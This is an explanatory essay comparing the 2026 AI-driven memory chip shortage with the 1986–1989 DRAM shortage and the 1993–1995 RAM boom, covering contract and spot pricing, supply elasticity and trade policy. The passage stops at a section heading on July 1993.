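# The 2026 AI memory shortage compared with the pandemic chip shortage and the 1990s RAM boom

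## The February 2026 comparison and how memory chips are sold

The 2026 memory shortage is a worldwide shortage of the chips that hold data in computers, phones, cars and servers. It developed during 2025, as companies building data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) bought a growing share of what a few memory makers could produce, and was continuing in late 2026. The worst-affected chip is dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the working memory commonly called RAM. Makers of ordinary electronics have paid sharply higher prices for it, and some have cut their production plans.

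Journalists and analysts looked for precedents for the 2026 memory shortage in the chip shortage of 2020–2023, which many people remember for closed factories and delayed shipments, and the RAM boom of the mid-1990s, which ended in a crash. Memory also ran short in 1986–1989 and 2016–2018, and these less famous episodes help separate causes that were mixed together in the other two. The main question is how a shortage that comes from demand for one kind of chip differs from one that people blame on disrupted production and transport.

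### The comparisons of February 2026

Combs (2026) wrote in *From PlayStations to smartphones, how the AI-induced RAM shortage might affect you*, an article in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, that RAM had not dominated the headlines like this since the mid-1990s. Combs was comparing news coverage and gave no prices from the 1990s or explanation of what caused the earlier boom, so the remark could be true even if the two shortages had little else in common.

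Patel, Wang and Xie (2026) had published a much fuller comparison, *Memory Mania*, for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis on 6 February. It sets the AI boom beside four earlier ones: the Windows PC boom that began in 1993, the smartphone and cloud boom of 2010, the data-centre boom of 2017–2018 and the pandemic boom. They say each began when a new use for memory arrived faster than the makers expected. Before the 1993, 2010 and pandemic booms, the makers had also just come through a slump and had been holding back on investment. Patel, Wang and Xie expect the AI boom to be bigger and longer than the earlier ones. Their subtitle calls it a "once-in-four-decades" shortage, which implies that the last comparable one was in about 1986, before the 1990s boom.

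In the Bloomberg article *Rampant AI Demand for Memory Is Fueling a Growing Chip Crisis*, Mochizuki (2026) saw "echoes" of the Covid-era shortage of cheap, basic car and power chips, which had paralysed carmakers from Ford to Volkswagen. The article attributed that shortage to "an unexpected surge in demand" from people working at home, and the new one to the memory industry's turn towards AI. On this account, demand caused both shortages, which complicates any contrast between a demand shortage now and a supply shortage then. Patel and colleagues described the pandemic as both a demand shock and a supply disruption, because lockdowns raised sales of PCs and servers while labour shortages, transport trouble and late equipment held back output.

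The German broadcaster DW's *AI-fueled chip shortage drives up smartphone prices* (2026) mentions the pandemic for a different reason. In it, Wolfgang Weber, who heads the German electrical and digital industry association, used the chip shortage of 2021–2023 to show how much a shortage can cost, recalling that it had cost Germany more than €102 billion. He did not claim that the causes were alike. DW also wrote that technology would become more expensive "not because demand is booming, but because supply can't keep up". This is compatible with the article's opening, which says surging demand for memory chips is driving up prices, although the two statements seem to conflict without some of the economics explained below.

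On 10 February, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum (2026) published an article on the DRAM shortage whose tags included the pandemic's "chip supply panic". On 19 February, Bajarin (2026) used the 2017–2018 boom for comparison in *Memory's $200B Inflection*. DRAM prices rose roughly 90% in that boom, and Bajarin projected a rise more than three times as large from 2025 to 2027.

Four claims run through this coverage, some of them stated outright and some only implied:

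- Demand from AI data centres caused the 2026 shortage, and lost production did not.
- Only memory is short, whereas the pandemic shortage hit many kinds of chip.
- The shortage will outlast the pandemic one.
- It resembles the RAM boom of the 1990s.

The claim that only memory is in short supply follows from Bloomberg's contrast between today's memory shortage and the pandemic shortage of car and power chips. A Reuters report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) found shortages in almost every type of memory, from the flash chips in USB drives to the most advanced memory for AI processors. Reuters also reported that Japanese shops were limiting how many hard-disk drives a customer could buy. Hard disks store data on magnetic platters, so the shortage is less neatly confined to memory chips than the claim suggests.

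The pandemic shortage lasted about three years, so the memory shortage, if dated from the middle of 2025, would have to run past the middle of 2028 to outlast it. In February the chief executive of Lenovo, Yang Yuanqing, said only that it would last at least through the rest of the year. Masters (2026), in *AI Has Rewritten the Semiconductor Memory Cycle*, a forecast from the research firm Gartner, expected supply to stay tight through 2027 for flash memory and 2030 for DRAM, with no real rebalancing before 2028. The Korean memory maker SK Hynix has since come round to a similar date. On 28 October it forecast that demand will exceed capacity until 2030, according to *SK Hynix прогнозирует глобальный дефицит памяти до 2030 года* (Открытые системы, 2026), a Russian trade-press item. SK Hynix sells memory and gains if customers believe this and sign long contracts, so its forecast deserves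 some discount.

People can compare the 2026 shortage to the 1990s in different ways. Combs compared the headlines. Patel and colleagues compared the cause, a new kind of computer that needs far more memory than the old kind. An investor would probably compare how the shortages end, but one that began like the 1993 shortage won't necessarily end like it.

### DRAM, HBM and NAND flash

A DRAM chip stores each bit as a small electric charge in a capacitor, and a single transistor controls access to it. The charge leaks, so the chip has to rewrite it many times a second, and the data is lost when the power goes off. But DRAM is fast and cheap, and nearly every computer, phone and server uses it to hold the data it is working on.

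High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, consists of stacks of DRAM chips, often eight or twelve high, wired together so that data can move in and out very quickly, which is what AI processors need. HBM begins on the same silicon wafers as ordinary DRAM, so a maker that starts more wafers for HBM has fewer left for laptop memory. NAND flash, a different kind of memory, keeps data without power and stores the photographs in a phone and the files on a solid-state drive.

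For decades, memory makers got more memory out of each wafer by shrinking the cells. Patel and colleagues compare a DRAM cell to a bucket that engineers kept making smaller until it resembled a drinking straw standing on end. A cell now holds only tens of thousands of electrons, and its charge is hard for the circuits that read it to distinguish from noise. The number of bits that fit in a given area of chip used to rise about a hundredfold in a decade, or nearly 60% a year. Over the past decade it has only doubled, which is about 7% a year. Much of the growth in supply used to come from each new generation of the technology, but now more of it has to come from new factory buildings.

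### A commodity with two prices

JEDEC, an industry body, publishes the specifications for each generation of DRAM. A memory module built to the standard works in any machine designed for that standard, whoever made the chips. PC makers therefore treat a gigabyte from Samsung as much the same as a gigabyte from Micron and buy the cheaper one. Patel and colleagues write that after JEDEC standardised one type of low-power DRAM for phones in 2009, suppliers of mobile memory also had less room to set their products apart and less power over the price. HBM is a partial exception, since a supplier has to qualify its stacks with the company whose processor will use them.

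As a result, if one maker loses output, its customers go to the others and everyone pays more, including companies that never bought from that maker. It also means that makers have to compete on cost. A company with a higher cost per bit than its rivals earns less, has less cash for the next generation of equipment, and so falls further behind. *Memory Mania* counts about twenty significant DRAM suppliers in the mid-1990s and three or four today. *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, names only three that serve the American market: Micron, SK Hynix and Samsung.

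Large buyers, such as phone makers and the hyperscalers (the few companies that run very large cloud data centres), negotiate a contract price with the memory makers, usually each month or quarter. Small firms, and large firms that have run short, pay the spot price for immediate delivery on the open market. Since most memory is sold under contract, unexpected changes in supply or demand fall on the small share sold on the spot market. Sellers who expect prices to rise add to the strain by holding back chips just when buyers are most anxious to get them. Suh Young-hwan, who runs three computer shops in Seoul, told Bloomberg that it was wiser to hold off doing business because prices would almost certainly be higher tomorrow.

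Contract prices follow spot prices with a delay. Briefly's *The Daring Attempt to End the Memory Shortage Crisis* quotes an industry veteran, Clarke, who said that the spot price was up to five times its September level and that the increase had already reached contracts. The same piece cites an analyst at Citrini Research who said DRAM prices rose around 40% in the last quarter of 2025. The two figures may not cover quite the same chips or months, but a reader who sees only the spot price could badly overestimate what a laptop maker is paying. Contracts also protect buyers for less time than before. A manager at a laptop maker told Bloomberg that Samsung had begun reviewing its supply contracts about every quarter instead of the usual once a year.

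### Slow to build, costly to stop

Demand for memory can change in weeks, because it takes only a decision to buy, but new supply needs a chip factory, or fab. A maker has to build it, install equipment worth billions of dollars, and then spend months refining the process, because many of the chips on each wafer are faulty at first. The Reuters report in The Philadelphia Inquirer put the wait for new capacity at two years or more, and CSIS says the plants that would relieve the American market are several years from opening.

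Makers have quicker ways to supply more memory, but these are limited. Their stocks can cover a sudden rise in orders for a while, but by late 2025 DRAM suppliers' stocks had fallen from between 13 and 17 weeks' worth to between two and four, according to the same Reuters report. A maker can also move an existing fab to a newer process node, or generation of manufacturing technology. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung's newest DRAM node yields about 70% more bits per wafer than the one two generations back, assuming equal shares of the chips work. In practice, the share of working chips starts low on a new node, and the fab may lose output while engineers change the equipment, so a node change may reduce supply for the first few months before greatly increasing it.

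So supply rises slowly, and it also falls slowly because nearly all the cost of a memory chip lies in the fab and its machines, which the maker has already paid for. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chip costs $3 to make, with $1.20 going on materials, power and wages and $1.80 on its share of the fab. If the price drops to $2, the maker books a loss of $1 on each chip. But stopping production would save only $1.20 and give up $2 of income, leaving the maker 80 cents worse off per chip. Other makers face the same choice, so they all keep producing into a falling market and push the price down further.

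Makers do eventually cut back in a slump, though they tend to do it late. Patel and colleagues put the share of capacity in use at roughly 95% in the strongest booms and as low as 50% in severe slumps. Makers also keep moving to newer nodes regardless of the market, and the number of bits keeps growing after demand has fallen. The need to run expensive lines at full capacity also explains why spot prices "crater" when there is too much memory and soar when there is too little, according to *Rising cost of traditional IT* (2026) by Uptime Institute, a data-centre research body.

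### The ordinary boom and bust

The delay in building fabs and the reluctance to stop running them together produce a cycle. *Why the AI Memory Shortage Could Keep DRAM and NAND Prices High*, by the chip-industry analysis firm TechInsights, describes its usual course, in which demand increases, prices rise, customers buy less, suppliers expand, and the market returns to balance. In practice, the market tends to overshoot into oversupply. All the makers see the same high price in the same months and order new capacity in response, and none of that capacity can lower the price until it is built. It then arrives all at once, often after customers have filled their warehouses, and the fabs keep running for the reasons above. According to Patel and colleagues, earlier memory booms mostly peaked and turned down within one or two years.

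The slump then leads to the next boom, because makers that have just lost a great deal of money delay new fabs and can't meet demand when a new use for memory appears. Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider®*, called the present shortage "in some ways" a classic reversal after the chip glut of 2023. If that is right, low investment a few years earlier caused part of the shortage that people blame on AI, and any large new source of demand would have exposed the lack of capacity.

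The industry calls an unusually large upturn a "supercycle", but people use the word differently. Hutcheson points out that economists reserve it for expansions that often last decades, such as electrification. By that standard a DRAM boom does not qualify, though AI as a whole might. SemiAnalysis applies it to the booms of 1993 and 2017–2018, both of which ended in a glut. Bloomberg reported a growing view in the industry that the AI supercycle is so broad that it may distort or even end the old pattern of boom and bust. That view is a forecast, and the size of the boom cannot prove it. Here, "supercycle" means an upturn that is larger or longer than usual, however it ends.

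### What a price rise can and cannot reveal

Elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity supplied or demanded changes when the price changes by 1%. For memory, the elasticities of supply and demand are probably both small in the short run. Makers cannot produce much more however high the price goes, and a company that has designed a phone around a certain amount of memory cannot easily ship it with half as much.

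From these two numbers comes a rough rule for the price:

percentage change in price ≈ percentage shift in demand or supply ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Suppose the supply elasticity is 0.1 and the demand elasticity is 0.3. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of the real market. If demand rises by 10%, buyers want 10% more memory than before at the old price. Makers won't supply that much at the old price, so the price rises by some percentage p. The higher price reduces the amount buyers want by 0.3p per cent and increases the amount makers produce by 0.1p per cent. Supply matches demand when 10 − 0.3p = 0.1p, which gives p = 25. The price therefore rises by 25%, and the quantity sold rises by a tenth of that, or 2.5%.

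If demand stays the same but a fire or an earthquake removes 10% of supply, a price rise of p per cent leads the makers still running to add 0.1p per cent and buyers to cut back by 0.3p per cent. Supply and demand balance when −10 + 0.1p = −0.3p, so the price again rises by 25%, but the quantity sold falls by 7.5%. Half the demand shock combined with half the supply shock also raises the price by 25%.

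| What happened | Price | Quantity sold |
|---|---|---|
| Demand up 10% | +25% | +2.5% |
| Supply down 10% | +25% | −7.5% |
| Demand up 5%, supply down 5% | +25% | −2.5% |

Prices alone cannot distinguish the 2026 shortage from the pandemic shortage or the 1990s boom, so a similar rise in prices does not show that the 2026 shortage is like either one. The comparison also requires quantities. If price and quantity both rose, demand must have risen, because buyers would not otherwise take more at a higher price, but if the price rose while the quantity fell, something must have reduced supply.

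The test is better at confirming demand as the main cause than at ruling it out. With these elasticities, demand has to increase by three times as much as supply is cut just to keep the quantity level. If the quantity rises, demand therefore accounts for at least three quarters of the upward pressure on prices. If it falls, the loss of supply accounts for more than a quarter, but demand could still be the main cause. This limit matters for the pandemic shortage.

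Supply should be measured in bits, since a maker can ship more memory on fewer wafers, and compared with the usual trend, since the industry ships more bits in most years than it did the year before. If shipments normally grow by 15% a year and in some year grow by only 8%, supply may well have suffered even though the total went up. Shipments can also exceed production while suppliers run down their stocks. When DRAM suppliers cut stocks from 13–17 weeks to 2–4, they ship roughly nine to fifteen weeks' worth of sales from inventory.

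The rule is an approximation that gets less accurate as the changes get bigger. If the elasticities stayed fixed, a 10% rise in demand would raise the price by about 27%, close to the rule's 25%, but a 40% rise would raise it by about 132%, compared with the rule's 100%. The elasticities also change. Once every fab is full, the supply elasticity falls towards zero, and the same 10% rise in demand then raises the price by a third. Buyers who have already made the easy savings may have nothing left to cut, or they may cancel the product.

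There is also disagreement about how buyers respond to price. Patel and colleagues call demand for memory "elastic", which to an economist would mean an elasticity above 1, though they also call elasticity a matter of "hot debate". They may well be right over several years, because cheap memory leads engineers to put more of it into their products. But an elasticity that high is hard to reconcile with how prices move over a few months, since at an elasticity of 1.2, a 10% rise in demand would raise the price by less than 8%.

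The figures from early 2026 suggest even lower numbers than those in the example. Mochizuki cites an estimate by the brokerage GF Securities that demand for DRAM exceeded supply by 4%. The rule as it stands predicts a 10% price rise from a 4% gap, but the price of one type of DRAM had risen 75% in a single month. Part of the discrepancy comes from the estimate, which left out the low stocks in some industries and measured the gap that remained after prices had already risen a long way. The 75% rise is also for one product, not the whole market. Even so, many buyers were probably hardly responding to price, or were ordering extra for fear of running short, which the rule would count as a further rise in demand.

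Whether the shortage looks like a rise in demand or a cut in supply depends on which market is meant. In the market for all DRAM, a surge of orders from AI data centres is a rise in demand, so the price goes up and the makers sell somewhat more. But in the market for the ordinary DRAM used in phones and laptops, the same surge can look like a cut in supply, because the makers have moved wafers to other customers. The price there goes up while the quantity sold falls. This is how DW could write in one article that demand was driving up prices and that supply was to blame. A phone maker in 2026 may face the same prices and shortages as it would after an earthquake, even with every fab in the industry running at full capacity.

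## The DRAM shortage of 1986–1989

In 1987 and 1988, computer makers outside Japan struggled to buy enough DRAM. Many of them blamed a 1986 trade agreement, in which the United States had pressed Japan to stop its chip makers from selling memory too cheaply. But chip makers were also changing to a new generation of chip, and computer sales were recovering from a slump, so economists have found it hard to say how much the agreement contributed.

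### The slump and the agreement

The shortage grew out of an earlier one. In January 1984 there were too few 64-kilobit chips to meet demand, so makers in the United States and abroad built more fabs (Garfinkel 1988, *The Story Behind the High Price of DRAMs*). By the middle of 1985, chips that had cost $5 sold for 25 cents. Demand had also weakened. Irwin (1996), in *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict*, reports that American microcomputer shipments grew fivefold between 1981 and 1984 and then fell by 8% in 1985, and that the memory-chip market shrank by 60%.

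Texas Instruments and Micron were the only American companies that kept selling DRAM on the open market. IBM and AT&T still made DRAM, but only for their own machines. Japanese makers also lost heavily, but many belonged to large electronics groups with close ties to banks and could keep investing through a slump (Irwin 1996, *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*). By 1986 Japanese firms had about 75% of the world DRAM market, up from under 30% in 1978.

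American makers accused their Japanese rivals of dumping, which in trade law means selling abroad for less than a "fair" price based on the home price or the cost of production. Irwin doubts that dumping explains the slump, and cites a government estimate that weaker demand accounted for three quarters of the fall in American chip companies' revenue in 1985. Even so, in March 1986 the US Commerce Department announced preliminary dumping margins averaging almost 40% on 256-kilobit and larger chips, and Japan settled to avoid duties on that scale.

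The two governments signed the US–Japan Semiconductor Agreement on 2 September 1986. Each quarter, the Commerce Department would set a minimum American price for each Japanese maker based on its reported costs. Japan also agreed, in vaguer terms, to prevent dumping in other countries. The first minimum prices relied on old cost data, and by late September the American price of a 256-kilobit chip had almost doubled. The next quarter's minimums were lower. Meanwhile, chips remained cheap in Asia, and Irwin repeats stories of traders flying them to Canada or Mexico and driving them over the border. A car boot supposedly held about 25,000 chips, enough to save a buyer more than $40,000 a trip.

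Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had to make the agreement work but had no legal power to order companies to produce less. It issued supply and demand forecasts that served as production targets, and it could delay export licences for makers that ignored them. In February 1987 it advised makers to cut output by 10%. Compliance was poor at first but improved after April, when President Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods, including computers and televisions.

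*Measurement of DRAM Prices* (Flamm, 1993) describes how the export controls worked. Japanese makers needed approval for their export prices, foreign buyers had to register with MITI, and each shipment needed a certificate from the company that made the chips. MITI also set informal quotas for each region. Japanese makers had 80–90% of world DRAM sales by then, so these rules in effect set a minimum price everywhere outside Japan.

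### A new chip and a recovering market

The production cuts came just as makers were moving from the 256-kilobit chip to the 1-megabit chip, which held four times as much data. An industry spokeswoman told Garfinkel that the new chip was much harder to make in high yields than anyone had anticipated. A maker that converted a production line lost its output of 256-kilobit chips and got too few working 1-megabit chips in return.

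The makers were also wary of expanding after the losses of 1985. Toshiba planned to invest 30 billion yen in the year to March 1988, down from 53 billion the year before, and NEC kept its budget flat at 40 billion, according to the newspaper report *Japanese rein in chip output*. Fujitsu raised its plan from 26 billion yen to 32 billion, but much of the industry's spending went on upgrading existing plants and preparing for the 4-megabit chip.

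Demand then recovered. July 1988 was the computer industry's nineteenth consecutive month of growth, and programs needed more memory. The original WordStar word processor ran in 48 kilobytes, while the 1988 version needed 256. In late 1988, Toshiba executive Tsuyoshi Kawanishi put that year's growth in the computer industry's demand for memory at 25%, according to Tech Monitor.

The change of generation meant the old chip could become scarcer while total memory output rose. The Atari magazine START (1988) printed estimates that the industry was making 66 million 256-kilobit chips a month, and that this would fall to about 50 million. Output of 1-megabit chips would more than double, to about 35 million a month by December. Total output measured in bits would therefore rise by about 40% or more while output of the older chip fell by a quarter, so a company whose circuit boards took only the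 older chip would benefit little from the increase.

### What buyers paid

Memory prices had fallen for twenty years before 1987. Flamm calls the increases of 1987 and 1988 the first substantial and sustained ones in the industry's recorded history. IC Insights' *Are the Major DRAM Suppliers Stunting DRAM Demand?* (2018) reports that the price per bit rose 45% in 1988, a record until 2017. Since the price per bit fell an average of 33% a year from 1978 to 2012, buyers in 1988 paid more than twice what they might have expected from the trend.

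Prices rose much more for buyers without contracts. Between early 1987 and early 1988, the contract price of a 256-kilobit chip in the United States rose by 60%, while spot prices in shops quadrupled, according to the weekly advertisements Flamm collected from a large retailer. Roepel (2026), in *The '80s Had A RAM And Oil Crisis Too*, reports a similar increase, from $2.95 to $12.45, but says it happened within weeks, whereas Flamm's series suggests it took about a year.

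By the autumn of 1988 the differences were very large. These are the prices that START took from Dataquest, a market research firm:

| Where the buyer got the chip | 256-kilobit chip | 1-megabit chip |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from a maker | $2.70–4 | $15–18 |
| From an authorised distributor | $6–9 | $20–30 |
| On the grey market, from independent brokers | $9.50–15 | $35–40 |

Irwin gives a price of about $2.20 for the 256-kilobit chip at the end of 1986 and $3.50 at the end of 1988. Those figures fit the contract price but badly understate what the rest of the market was paying. An industry source told Flamm in early 1989 that makers sold about 70% of DRAM directly to large users, while distributors and the grey market supplied 15% each. Weighting the midpoint of each price range in the table by those shares gives an average price of about $5.30 for a 256-kilobit chip, well over twice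 Irwin's 1986 price.

The table also suggests that the shortage was worst for buyers of older chips on the grey market. Four of these chips held as much as one new 1-megabit chip, but cost $38 to $60 there, more than the new chip. Buyers dealing directly with makers paid roughly $11 to $16 for four, slightly less than for a 1-megabit chip.

### Rationing and delayed computers

Paying more did not always get a company enough DRAM. Hewlett-Packard put off a new portable computer planned for the summer of 1988 because it could not get enough for both that machine and its existing ones. Nintendo delayed the American release of a Zelda game. Digital Equipment raised its computer prices by an average of 3.5% in June and the price of its memory expansion systems by 35%, according to Garfinkel.

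Contracts gave buyers only partial protection. Flamm reports that they were often informal commitments, and that makers generally honoured the agreed price but cancelled or reduced some customers' orders. Japanese makers tended to serve long-standing customers first. Convex, which built supercomputers with very large memories, told Garfinkel that it had never had trouble getting chips because it stayed with a favoured supplier, even when that meant overpaying in good times.

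Some of the orders were probably duplicates. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represented American chip makers, warned in 1988 that users place two or three orders for the same shipment when they expect a shortage. Tech Monitor published the warning as part of the SIA's defence of the 1986 agreement. Makers who suspected duplicate orders had another reason not to build fabs.

### How much the agreement caused

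The SIA had lobbied for the agreement and denied that it caused the shortage. Its best argument was that a minimum price has no direct effect once the market price is well above it. By July 1988 American buyers were paying three to five times the minimum, according to BusinessWeek's *Today the Chips, Tomorrow the Machines* (1988). The SIA also pointed out that memory had run short in 1975, 1980 and 1984 without any agreement. Makers had built the 1-megabit lines they used in 1988 during 1985 and 1986, when they were losing money, so on this view the shortage was the usual result of a slump.

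This argument is persuasive about the minimum prices but leaves out MITI's guidance on output. If makers produce less or postpone a fab because the ministry wants higher prices, buyers go short later, whatever the official minimum is by then. Irwin writes that by 1988 the cutbacks had affected decisions to invest in capacity. He also thinks the controls may have helped Japanese makers coordinate without an explicit cartel, since they had become used to restraining output together. From 1989 MITI intervened less, yet American prices stayed well above the minimums. Collusion would explain this, though ordinary scarcity could have had the same effect.

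Flamm gives the agreement a larger role than the SIA does. Earlier shortages had not stopped the long fall in memory prices, so anyone who treats 1988 as an ordinary cyclical shortage has to explain why prices rose so much that time. In a paper mainly about measuring prices, Flamm writes that the agreement "may have catalyzed" the reversal. Reason's *When the Chips Are Down* cites a bolder estimate by Flamm, that the agreement added more than $100 to the price of a $600 personal computer. The timing doesn't show whether the agreement caused the increase, because the difficult new chip and the recovery in computer sales arrived in the same two years.

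Prices inside Japan are more helpful for identifying the cause. Chips are small and cheap to ship, so low yields or a worldwide rise in demand should have raised prices in Tokyo about as much as in California. But Irwin notes that long-term supply prices in Japan hardly changed, and Dataquest's *Semiconductor User Information Service Newsletters 1988-1989* (1989) reports that in March 1989 buyers elsewhere could still expect to pay 18–21% more than Japanese buyers. The export controls are the obvious explanation for much of that gap, although Japanese makers' loyalty to old customers probably explains some of it. Baldwin (1994) concludes in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* that the minimum prices put chip users outside Japan at a disadvantage and guaranteed unusually high profits to memory makers, about 90% of them Japanese.

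The agreement also set minimum prices for EPROMs, a type of memory chip that holds its data without power, but their price did not soar. American companies had never left the EPROM market, and Japanese makers had a much smaller share of it. So the agreement seems to have done the most damage where the slump had already removed alternative suppliers. The comparison is imperfect, since demand for DRAM may have grown faster than demand for EPROMs.

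Irwin concludes that the price rise "mainly reflected a surge in demand" from the computer industry, as well as the MITI cutbacks. Neither Irwin nor Flamm, in these studies, gives the percentage of the rise due to each cause. The regional price gap is good evidence that the agreement made the shortage worse outside Japan, but it is little help in estimating how severe the worldwide shortage would have been without the agreement.

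### How the shortage ended

The 1-megabit chip eventually became plentiful. In December 1988 Dataquest (1988) still found 256-kilobit chips in short supply, but buyers' waiting times shortened in February 1989 and again in March. Sales of computers and other equipment rose in March, which suggests that supply was catching up and demand had not collapsed. Dataquest expected supply and demand for the 1-megabit chip to balance by early in the third quarter, and already warned that chip supply might overshoot. A few months earlier, Kawanishi, speaking for a company that sold memory, had told investors that the shortage would last another three years.

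High prices drew in new capacity and hastened the entry of the Korean companies Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai, which the export controls did not cover. NMB, a smaller Japanese producer, switched a factory intended for 1-megabit chips to 256-kilobit chips. American companies mostly stayed out because they feared another slump like the one in 1985. Several of them and their customers backed a joint venture called U.S. Memories in June 1989, but it collapsed the following January after other large buyers, including Apple, would not commit to buying its chips. Patel and colleagues point out that many of the surviving suppliers were in poor shape when the next boom began.

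The shortage ended while the minimum prices were still in force, which is further evidence that the minimums alone had not caused it. MITI's looser control of output from 1989 may have helped to end it. IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem formed a lobby group against the minimums in early 1989, and the two governments dropped them in 1991.

### A shortage confined mostly to memory

Other kinds of chip did not run short in the same way. In early 1989 makers of custom logic chips were in a fierce price war, and Dataquest found that high-speed microprocessors did not compete with DRAM for fab space. The exception was slow static RAM, another type of memory, which manufacturers produced to keep their fabs busy in quiet periods. When DRAM became more profitable, they switched those lines to DRAM, and buyers of slow static RAM went short for a year or more. Phone and laptop makers have similarly lost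 supply to HBM in 2026.

A shortage confined largely to memory is weak evidence of a demand boom like the one in AI. Demand did increase in 1988, and Irwin may be right that it mattered most. But Kawanishi's 25% was not an extraordinary growth rate, if he meant bits. With the price per bit falling by a third a year, makers had to ship about 50% more bits each year just to keep their revenue level. Buyers would no doubt have taken more if they could have found the chips, so the figure understates demand, but the industry had met growth faster than 25% before while prices fell. In 1988 it had fewer independent suppliers, a new chip with poor yields and a ministry that had been asking for less output, so a fairly ordinary recovery in demand may have been enough to cause a severe shortage.

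## The RAM boom of 1993–1995 and the crash that followed

Memory ran short again in the second half of 1992 and stayed short until late 1995. Demand was growing much faster than it had in 1988, because people were buying more personal computers and each new one needed far more memory. Memory makers eventually increased output so much that prices fell by more than 90% over the next three years.

### More memory in more computers

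Before Windows, most PCs displayed text and ran one program at a time. A graphical operating system uses more DRAM because it draws every window and icon as a picture and lets people keep several programs open. Patel and colleagues estimate that Windows raised the memory in an average PC from about 1–2 megabytes (MB) to 4–8 MB. PC sales also rose, from slightly under 40 million in 1993 (Dataquest's *Memories Worldwide*, 1995 edition) to about 60 million in 1995 (1997 edition).

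These increases multiply each other. At the middle of each range, 40 million PCs with 1.5 MB each need 60 million MB of DRAM, while 60 million PCs with 6 MB each need 360 million MB, six times as much. If the memory in each PC had stayed the same, the extra sales would have raised demand by only half.

Patel and colleagues don't say exactly how long the memory in a PC took to quadruple. At Dataquest's long-run growth rate of 30% a year, it would take more than five years, so sixfold is probably too high an estimate of the rise in demand during the boom alone. As a rough check, world DRAM sales rose nearly fivefold, from $8.5 billion in 1992 to $41.8 billion in 1995. The price per bit changed fairly little in those years, so most of the increase must have come from extra bits, and PCs used more than two-thirds of all DRAM.

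PC makers also kept adding memory even though its price was not falling, partly because new software needed it and partly because cheaper processors and other components left more of a machine's budget for DRAM. In June 1995 Dataquest called demand for DRAM "unyielding" and expected it to stay that way through 1996. The cheapest PCs of 1994, built around Intel's 486 processor, came with 4 MB of memory, while machines with its successor, the Pentium, needed at least 8 MB. Dataquest expected more than 20 million Pentium-class PCs to ship in 1995.

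### Full factories and a late chip

About twenty companies made significant amounts of DRAM, and in 1993 and 1994 most of their fabs were running at full capacity. Patel and colleagues write that a long slump in the late 1980s had held back investment and left the makers with uneven yields. Makers earned unusually high profits during the 1988 shortage, so the slump probably began after it ended. The makers reacted slowly to the 1990s shortage. The Japanese companies did not increase their capital spending until the last quarter of 1993, more than a year after it began.

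Dataquest estimated that RAM supply fell short of demand by nearly 20% in 1994. It calculated demand from forecasts of how many computers, printers, games consoles and other machines companies would build, so the estimate depends on the accuracy of those forecasts. The shortage also had a technical cause, which helps explain why it lasted so long and ended so abruptly.

The Pentium read 64 bits from memory at once, and the usual DRAM chip supplied four, so a Pentium PC needed sixteen chips. Sixteen 4-megabit chips held 8 MB, which suited a Pentium PC well, but sixteen of the newer 16-megabit chips held 32 MB, far more than most buyers needed or could afford. PC makers therefore wanted a 16-megabit chip that supplied 16 bits at a time, because four of those would serve the processor and hold 8 MB.

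Chipmakers waited to introduce this wider chip until they had good yields on the older designs, and then found it unusually hard to design and test. It reached volume production about 18 months after buyers wanted it. In February 1995 Dataquest estimated that more than half of the demand for it was unmet, compared with 10% for the most common 4-megabit chip. PC makers had to replace each wide chip they couldn't get with four smaller ones, which made the smaller chips scarce as well.

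Meanwhile, many makers were installing equipment that could produce either 4-megabit or 16-megabit chips, but were still using it for 4-megabit chips. Dataquest estimated that converting such a line to 16-megabit chips would double or triple its output of bits with little new spending. At the end of 1994 the industry was making slightly more than 600 trillion bits a month. Converting every such line would have raised that to almost 800 trillion, enough to eliminate the shortfall. Much of the capacity needed to end the shortage was therefore in place a year before it ended.

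### Three years of flat prices

John McCallum, a retired computer science professor, compiled the longest series of memory prices. It records the cheapest memory on sale at retail, according to Stanford's *Memory Prices*, so it does not measure what large computer makers paid under contract. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* finds in these data that the price fell about tenfold every five years from 1957 to 2020. That is a fall of 37% a year, slightly faster than the 33% average for 1978–2012 from industry sales data.

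Memory prices usually fall about as fast as the industry can cut its cost per megabit, according to Micron's *Form 10-K/A* (1996), part of the company's annual filing to the US stock market regulator. From 1993 to 1995, costs kept falling but prices did not. Micron's gross margin on memory, the share of revenue left after manufacturing costs, rose from 57% in its 1994 financial year to 65% in 1995.

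Companies that sold or tracked DRAM at the time described milder price changes than the sharp rise in spot and contract prices that Patel and colleagues report for 1993 and 1994. Micron called its average DRAM prices "relatively stable" from 1993 to 1995. In March 1995 Dataquest said that 4-megabit prices had "slowly risen" since the third quarter of 1992, and Japanese makers told its analysts that they had kept the average price at 1,200 yen since mid-1992. That was worth about $9.50 in mid-1992 and a little over $13 in March 1995, so much of the slow rise that American buyers saw came from the stronger yen.

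Surviving retail prices also look fairly flat. A 1 MB module, a small circuit card carrying several chips, cost $33 in early July 1993. On a forum for old computers, BitWrangler remembers paying about $100 per megabyte around 1994, while rasz_pl lists a 4 MB module at $150 in December 1994, or $37.50 per megabyte. This is weak evidence, but the lower figure fits the 1993 price much better.

Flat prices hurt buyers who had planned on the usual decline. If memory had become 37% cheaper each year, a megabyte in 1995 would have cost a quarter of its 1992 price. Buyers still paying the 1992 price were therefore paying about four times what the long-run trend implied, or a little over three times if the normal decline was 33%. Each PC also needed several times as much memory as before, so the memory cost per machine rose. At $13 a chip, 8 MB of DRAM for a Pentium PC cost about $210.

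The makers could have charged more as spot prices climbed, but according to Dataquest most wanted to preserve close relationships with their regular customers. The Japanese companies said they had passed up every opportunity to raise prices. That account is self-serving, but the gap between spot and contract prices supports it. The makers instead rationed chips, giving large customers an allocation at the contract price. In 1994 and 1995, some small computer makers turned to firms such as Kingston, which bought chips and assembled them into modules. Dataquest later reported that those firms' revenue grew from $2 billion in 1992 to $6.9 billion in 1995.

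### The explosion of July 1993

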